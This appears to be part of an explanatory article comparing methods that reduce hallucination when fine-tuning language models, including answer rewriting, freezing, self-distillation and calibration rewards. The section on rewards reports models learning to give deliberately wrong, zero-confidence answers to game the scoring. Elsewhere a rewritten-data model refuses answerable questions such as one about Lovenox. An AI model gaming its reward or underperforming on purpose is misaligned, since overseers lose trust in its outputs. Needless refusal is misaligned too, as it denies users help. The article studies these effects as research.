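If $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of supporting and contradicting answers to question $j$, the test in step 5 is

$$\bigl|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\bigr| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\bigr| \le 2$$

The first condition guards against a question that gives the answer away, and the second allows for questions that are too vague. Here is how the test might go for the claim that metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30, with invented questions and answers:

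| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below what eGFR is metformin contraindicated? | 30 (supports) | 30 (supports) |
| When does poor kidney function rule out metformin? | Below an eGFR of 30 (supports) | Below an eGFR of 45 (contradicts) |
| Which kidney test result means a patient must not take metformin? | An eGFR under 30 (supports) | High creatinine (unrelated) |
| What is the lowest eGFR at which a patient may take metformin? | 30 (supports) | 60 (contradicts) |
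| How do doctors check that a patient's kidneys can cope with metformin? | With a blood test (unrelated) | By measuring eGFR (unrelated) |

Four questions received a supporting answer and two received a contradicting one, so the claim stays. If the model had answered the last question with "The eGFR must be above 60", three questions would have received a contradicting answer and the claim would be removed, even though half of the ten answers were right.

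True claims can fail the test. One training answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The starting model answered 27% all ten times, giving dark matter's share of all matter and energy combined, so Recall Rewrite removed the 85% figure. In another answer, it replaced the one pound of vegetation a groundhog eats each day with "a modest amount". Such edits keep the style almost intact, and the median rewritten answer retained 97% of its original length. But they can make an answer less useful, for example by giving only "a low eGFR" to a doctor who needs the cut-off for metformin.

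The method also wrongly cut the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, because three of the ten answers named the wrong city, although nine gave the right year. Since it doesn't check whether claims are true, it keeps an error in the training answer if the model's own answers repeat it.

Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The method removed 21% of the claims that needed stored knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. The process cost $43.98, or just over a cent per example, but the researchers think large training sets will need something cheaper.

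### What the methods gain and what they cost

The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B, leaving out refusals.

| Training answers | WildHalu: share supported | WildHalu: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 8,059 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 45.1% | 5,043 |
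| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 42.3% | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable answers but also the fewest supported claims. By these figures, it cut unsupported claims on WildHalu from about 2,500 to 1,200 but also lost 1,900 supported ones. UNITcut reduced unsupported claims only to about 1,900 but lost no supported ones. For a tool that drafts text for a specialist to check, UNITcut may be the better choice.

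Some of the losses were unnecessary. When asked about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, the Recall Rewrite model refused to answer, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning made 21 claims, all supported. In other cases, the method brought out knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning had obscured. The ordinary model described Monocle3, which is software for analysing gene activity in single cells, as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease. The Recall Rewrite model correctly identified it and made no false claims.

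Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies came from the refusals in its training data. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals from 302 to 100, the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's. On WildHalu, it fell only from 84.2% to 82.8%.

To isolate the effect of unknown facts, researchers trained three models on the same prompts. The training sets each had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and were meant to differ only in the share of known facts in the answers.

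| Known facts in the answers | WildHalu: share supported | WildHalu: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 5,418 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 5,806 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 4,458 | 39.1% | 4 |

This is good evidence that unknown facts do harm in realistic training answers as well as in short quiz questions. But the harm didn't grow steadily, since answers with half their facts unknown were as bad as answers with all their facts unknown. The answers also shrank from 16.5 claims to 12.6 as the share of known facts fell, because there were fewer unknown facts to choose from.

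All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known facts refused often. Refusals may teach a model where its knowledge ends only if the other training answers stay within what it knows. Even the model trained on no known facts scored higher on WildHalu than the model with ordinary fine-tuning (79.0% against 76.6%), so the refusals or the smaller training set probably helped too.

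Recall Rewrite also raised the supported share on WildHalu in a second model, OLMo 3 7B, from 77.9% to 82.7%. It lowered Qwen3 4B's average score by only 0.9 points across four tests, which covered coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions.

### Changing the training instead of the answers

Developers can also leave the answers unchanged and exclude risky facts, such as a doubtful drug dose, from the training loss. With this technique, called masking, the model is not trained to reproduce the dose. But it still learns the words around the dose, so it may learn that a dose belongs there.

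Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, add a penalty for being too sure of risky words. (Hu and colleagues' persona adapter has the same name but is unrelated.) They first label the factual words in each training answer and give each sentence a risk score, which also rises if the sentence relies on a risky earlier one. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t\bigl(-\log(1-p_t)\bigr)$$

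where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the training word at position $t$, $\alpha_t$ is larger for riskier words and zero for non-factual ones, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of factual words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Before weighting, a word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 and one with 0.5 adds 0.7. The penalty applies only while the training word is the model's first choice and would remain so after the correction. An unknown dose therefore escapes it until the model has started to learn that dose.

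Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with two other methods. NOVA drops whole training examples that look unfamiliar to the model, and SEAL lets the model put probability on a special "reject" token instead of the training word. The table gives average scores on three factual tests:

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| SEAL | 73.0 | 75.0 | 71.4 |
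| NOVA | 74.4 | 74.9 | 67.2 |
| PRISM | 74.5 | 75.7 | 72.9 |

PRISM did best with all three models, but its lead was often small. With Qwen3 4B, masking without the penalty scored 73.8, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The tests also supplied the model with relevant passages, so they mostly measure how well it uses a text, and a model that invents doses from memory could still do well on them.

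Another option is to keep the unknown facts and finish training on known ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* calls this KnownPatch and tests it by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on facts about people it didn't know about, then on a small set of facts it already knew. With a final set of 5%, the model recovered much of the accuracy on old facts that it lost when the same data came in random order. With 20%, it came close to a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy improved even on kinds of fact that the final set left out.

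KnownPatch is attractive for specialist models because developers need to find only a few facts the model clearly knows, rather than every fact it doesn't know. But the tests covered old facts about invented people and real-world trivia. They don't show how many of the new facts the model still knows after the final stage, which matters if a company is training the model on its own products.

Training a model to say "I don't know" works for short questions, but longer answers are harder because they should leave out only the details the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues note that such answers can be expensive to collect, but Recall Rewrite produces them automatically. It raised the share of questions about made-up concepts that the model rightly refused from 43.9% to 66.3%. However, the model also refused more questions that had an answer, and the share of its refusals that were justified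 fell from 79.0% to 71.4%.

### When the missing facts are the reason for training

Recall Rewrite does not teach a model new facts, because it removes facts the model doesn't know from the training answers. If a hospital used it on answers containing this year's dosing guidelines, the model would sound like a doctor and avoid guessing, but it would not learn any new doses. Becker and colleagues did not test the method on specialist data, where a model would probably know fewer of the facts and the method would cut more. They argue that supervised fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts in any case, because models need many examples to learn a fact reliably and this stage of training is short. For new facts they recommend retrieval or continued pre-training, meaning more next-word training on text from the field. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), which they cite, compares fine-tuning with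 retrieval as ways of adding knowledge.

Retrieval suits facts that change often or that a reader needs to check, such as doses and case law. In a small experiment by Lin and colleagues, giving a model documents while it wrote biographies made them more accurate, but fine-tuning it on those biographies did not improve its accuracy. *FineTuneBench* (2024) points out that models don't reliably follow a supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pre-training. A model given a revised guideline may therefore still answer from the old one. Training can help with this. Becker and colleagues describe work on climate questions in which removing training answers that strayed from the supplied documents made a model more faithful to them.

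Continued pre-training makes more sense for stable knowledge that the model needs in almost every answer, such as the terms and basic principles of a field. This training requires a lot of varied text. Dang and colleagues taught their Qwen model about invented people by training it on up to 50 rewordings of each short biography. Even so, the model could answer only just over half of the questions about people left out of the fine-tuning. Learning new facts at this stage can also damage the model's knowledge of old ones, especially over many weight updates.

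A developer can combine the two approaches with knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. The developer could first continue pre-training on the field's textbooks, then run Recall Rewrite with the updated model as the starting model. Facts the model had learned from the textbooks would now pass the test and stay in the training answers, and retrieval could supply the facts that still failed.

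## How to limit what training changes and reward calibrated answers

Developers can also leave the training answers as they are and limit how much training changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first trains only part of the network, which stops the model from learning most new facts. The second, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts but penalises it for departing from its earlier answers. Neither method is designed to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, but developers can change the reward to try to achieve that.

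### Training only part of the network

The feed-forward layers between a language model's attention layers seem to hold much of its stored knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues kept the weights of one kind of layer fixed and trained the other kind on their mixture of known and unknown facts.

Training only the attention layers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 the format (it answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly) but just 1% of the new facts. Its accuracy on old facts outside the training set was 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the feed-forward layers taught it 94.1% of the new facts, but its accuracy on old ones was 78.2%, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

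Old facts seem to be protected because the model learns fewer new ones, whichever part of the network is trained. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller pieces of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 9% of the new facts and scored 92% on the old ones, or learned 24% and scored 88%, depending on the piece. The right piece to train also depends on the model. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights no longer protected old facts, and the researchers had to train just one of the four kinds of attention matrix.

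### Self-distillation

Self-distillation adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \text{KL}\bigl(\text{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_j/\tau)\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. In the second, $z_j$ contains the model's scores for every possible token at position $j$, and $z^{\text{teacher}}_j$ contains the scores from the teacher, a frozen earlier copy of the same model. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as the model gives less probability to tokens that have high probability under the teacher. $M$ is the set of token positions, so dividing the sum by $|M|$ gives an average. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the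 less likely tokens count, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The training has three steps:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the format.
2. Freeze a copy of this model as the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

The results depended on when the teacher was copied. Copying it before step 1 slowed the learning of new facts and gave the lowest accuracy on old ones. Copying it after more passes also protected old facts less well.

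A model can learn a new fact despite a penalty for departing from its old answers. Suppose the teacher's guesses for which country the invented town of Bergadena is in are Italy at 60%, Spain at 30% and Greece at 10%, and the training answer is Greece. If $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1, the loss is lowest halfway between the training answer and the teacher's guesses: Greece at 55%, Italy at 30% and Spain at 15%. The model now answers "Greece", but Italy and Spain keep half their original probability. Ordinary fine-tuning would push both towards zero, and because similar names interfere with one another, it could also weaken the link between Milan and Italy. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the percentages differ, but the training answer still has the highest probability.

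The table compares self-distillation with the alternatives, each at its best setting.

| Training | Accuracy on old facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
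| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

In the two larger models, self-distillation kept accuracy on old facts at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning. It helped even more with facts the models only half knew, where accuracy was 62–65% instead of 45–49%. It did not help with facts that the smallest model barely knew to begin with.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on the Alpaca instructions, which are closer to real training data than one-line facts. They measured answer quality by having Llama 3.3 70B compare the model's answers to 200 instructions against reference answers.

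| Training | Answers preferred to the reference | Final accuracy on old facts | Change from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |

Both methods preserved more factual accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. The differences in preference are less certain, because the starting model's own score varied by two points between runs. Ordinary fine-tuning reached the peak accuracy on old facts, 86.9%, after three of its five passes, and a developer who stopped there would have matched the factual score of either method. But the developer would have needed a test of old facts to know when to stop. Choosing by preference scores would have meant stopping after the fourth pass, when accuracy on old facts had already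 fallen to 80.3%.

### When the teacher knows the new answer

Other forms of self-distillation have protected old knowledge less well. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) taught facts from recent news to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned from a teacher that saw the correct answer in its prompt and changed slowly along with the model. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell by 14 to 22 points, about as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. When the teacher instead corrected the model's own attempts, scores fell by less than 5 points, but the models could answer at most about 10% of the news questions, compared with 36–48% after ordinary fine-tuning.

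A teacher that already has the new answer pulls the model towards it, while Kaplan and colleagues' teacher pulls the model back towards what it said before. That may explain the different results, but the tests also differed. Kaplan and colleagues measured old facts of the same kinds as the training questions, so their results may not hold for common misconceptions. Zhu and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for moving away from the original model, before any fine-tuning. When the penalty was strong enough to have a noticeable effect, the model learned far fewer new facts, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a teacher needs to learn the format first.

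*MixSD* (2026) has the model write its own training answers, taking each token either from the model with the new fact in its prompt or from the model without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of invented facts lowered Qwen3 8B's average on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge from 72.2% to 46.1%. With an even mixture of the two sources, the average was 72.4% and the model learned 97% of the facts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model still lost 16 points with this method. The method also replaces the specialist's wording with the model's own, which is a drawback for expert fine-tuning.

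### Why penalties on the weights help less

The other methods in Kaplan and colleagues' table restrict the weights instead of the answers. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. The distance penalty pulls the weights back towards an earlier copy, and elastic weight consolidation does the same but pulls hardest on weights that seem important for old knowledge. LoRA confines the change to small added matrices. These methods can limit the size or form of a change without limiting its effect on particular facts. Even a small change does a lot of harm if it alters the answers for hundreds of similar names.

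Kaplan and colleagues tested which part of the self-distillation penalty matters, again using the 10,000 made-up places with realistic names. Training on these had lowered the model's accuracy on old facts by about 10 points. Penalising changes only in the teacher's 76 most likely tokens reduced the drop to about 3 points, while penalising changes in 76 random tokens left it at about 10. The penalty therefore has to limit changes in the probabilities of plausible rival answers.

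Stronger weight penalties preserved old facts only by keeping the model from learning new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, the model scored 86.9% on old facts, but the share of new facts it learned fell to 44.4%. This method normally uses data from the earlier training, which the researchers didn't have, so they used a sample of known facts to estimate which weights were important. Better estimates might improve the results.

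LoRA has a stronger record at preserving skills. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the small language model BERT learned several language tasks in turn. It lost 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but LoRA also gave a lower final average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%). *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA caused a substantial loss of earlier abilities, and recovered about 4 points by penalizing changes to sensitive weights.

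Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, looked for the number of new facts at which other answers begin to suffer. They taught Llama 3.1 8B between one and 3,000 facts using the smallest possible adapter. Capacity was not the problem, since the model learned 98% of the facts even with 3,000 of them. But other abilities declined long before that:

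| New facts | TruthfulQA | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 30.5% | 61.5% |
| 100 | 30.4% | 66.3% |
| 500 | 29.0% | 64.9% |
| 3,000 | 29.4% | 57.9% |

These results don't show a safe number of facts to train on. Training on ten facts lowered the model's MMLU score more than training on a hundred, perhaps because the model saw so few different answers. After training on ten facts, it began answering thousands of unrelated questions with "Alençon", the name of a French town. Before this training, the model declined to answer 15% of the test questions for lack of information. After training on ten or more facts, it almost never declined.

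Adding ten rewordings of each question to the 500-fact set raised the TruthfulQA score to 34.3% but lowered the MMLU score to 56.6%. Adding ten known facts for each new one lowered the MMLU score to 55.4% and barely changed the TruthfulQA score. Pletenev and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high as Kaplan and colleagues did, so a lower rate might do less harm.

All of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models may forget less, or may need different settings.

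### A reward for honest confidence

Limiting forgetting preserves correct answers but doesn't teach a model to admit doubt about the rest. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ after each answer and combined the reward for being right with the Brier score:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

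$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so stating that probability gives the highest expected reward. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing a bad answer that is easy to predict will fail.

Suppose a model is asked for the eGFR cut-off for metformin, and its answer of 30 has a 70% chance of being right while 45 has a 20% chance:

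| Answer and stated confidence | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward, correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, with 70% confidence | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 30, with 99% confidence | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 45, with 20% confidence | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, with 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

If a model is right 70% of the time, the combined reward is higher on average when it claims 70% confidence than when it claims 99%, while a reward for correctness alone is the same either way. The combined reward doesn't stop the model from guessing. A model with a 5% chance of naming the right dose of the fictional drug tervadine would still earn slightly more by naming one than by giving a wrong answer on purpose. But it would earn the most by stating 5% confidence, and claiming 99% instead would lower its average reward by 0.88 points. A developer could then withhold every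 answer below a chosen confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about supplied passages, some of which lacked the information needed. The model trained with the combined reward for correctness and calibration got 62.1% right, with an expected calibration error of 0.03. A second model, rewarded only for correctness, got 63.0% right, with an error of 0.37. Asking the second model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Accuracy in mathematics was also almost the same with both rewards (72.7% and 72.9%), although Ma and colleagues found that combining the two goals in one reward reduced accuracy in mathematics.

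Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar material. On six other tests, covering general knowledge, science and mathematics, the calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward, compared with 0.46 for correctness alone and 0.40 for the starting model. Answers on the training task also became longer, at 249 tokens instead of 92, because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Leaving out the analysis cut the answers to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error on that task from 0.03 to 0.09.

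### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

A small change to the reward formula can remove the incentive to give calibrated answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* compared reward schemes on three models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on questions about passages, with some of the passages missing.

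| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score alone, the model learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which get a perfect score. Doubling the Brier term creates the same incentive on hard questions. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes $2p^2 - p$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores zero. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors without limit, a deliberate error has the higher expected reward until $p$ reaches about 65%.

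Some of these wrong answers were responses like "Unknown", which a doctor might want on a hard question. But the incentive doesn't reliably produce useful caution. On one set of mathematics problems, the double Brier score reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even on the easy ones.

Rewards can also favour caution without encouraging errors, by penalising overconfidence more than equally large underconfidence. Models trained this way were generally less overconfident than the others. One cautious reward kept accuracy close to normal on most of the data but reduced it from 53% to 33% on the easy problems in that same mathematics set.

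### Confidence for each claim

A paragraph of medical advice may contain ten claims, some much more likely to be correct than others, so one confidence score for the whole answer is of little use. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence score for each, then write the answer using only the claims that scored above a chosen threshold.

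Liu and Wang first added up the rewards for correctness and calibration over all the claims. This gave a weak signal, because the training method compares several complete answers to the same question, and those answers contain different claims. In an invented example, two answers contain ten claims each. The first has nine true claims and one false one, all given 95% confidence. The second has six true claims, at 90%, and four false ones, at 10%. The second answer's confidence scores separate true claims from false ones far better, but under this formula the first answer scores 12.1 points and the second 9.9. Training would then reinforce everything in the first answer, including its 95% confidence in a false claim. As true claims became more common, high confidence in every claim was rewarded more often, and about 95% of the model's confidence scores rose above 0.9.

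Liu and Wang therefore trained confidence separately. They checked each claim against web search results and had a larger model correct the confidence scores while leaving the claims unchanged. They then used preference tuning to favour the corrected version over the original. Both versions made the same claims, so the model could learn only how confident to be. In a later stage, they rewarded true claims without changing the tokens that express confidence.

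| Training | True claims | Calibration error | Separation of true from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| One combined reward | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| Separate stages | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

These figures come from FactBench, a test of long answers. The separate stages did best, though the combined reward came close on everything except separating true claims from false ones. Even with separate stages, a true claim had higher confidence than a false one only two times in three, so a confidence threshold will let many errors through and discard many true claims. In biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% in the starting model to 65.9%, but the new confidence scores distinguished true claims from false ones no better than the starting model's token probabilities had.

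The training signal and the evaluation scores both came from VeriScore, whose ratings only loosely match human judgments. Part of the gain could therefore reflect claims that VeriScore rates highly rather than greater accuracy.

### Choosing a remedy by purpose

| Purpose | Remedy | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert style only | Train a small part of the attention layers | 93% accuracy on old facts, against 78% | Almost no new facts; the right part varies between models |
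| Expert style and new facts | Self-distillation from a frozen copy | 91% accuracy on old facts, against 78%, with 93% of new facts learned | A second copy of the model must run during training; developers need a set of known facts |
| Calibrated short answers | Reward for correctness and Brier score | Calibration error of 0.03, against 0.37 | Every training question needs a checkable answer; calibration is worse on other subjects |
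| Calibrated long advice | Separate training of confidence for each claim | 84% true claims, against 78%, and somewhat better separation | Fact-checking of every training claim, a larger model and several training stages |

Developers who only want to change a model's style could use freezing, rewrite the training answers to fit what the model knows, or do both. Freezing takes less work because nobody has to check what the model knows, but the model may still learn to write in an assured tone about things it doesn't know. Self-distillation doesn't make new facts easy to update, so retrieval is still the safer choice for drug doses.

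None of these experiments trained a model on expert-style answers from medicine or law, so developers would have to test the remedies on their own data and take particular care when combining them. Damani and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples to teach a model to analyse its uncertainty, then trained it with the combined reward. Its calibration error on unfamiliar subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.
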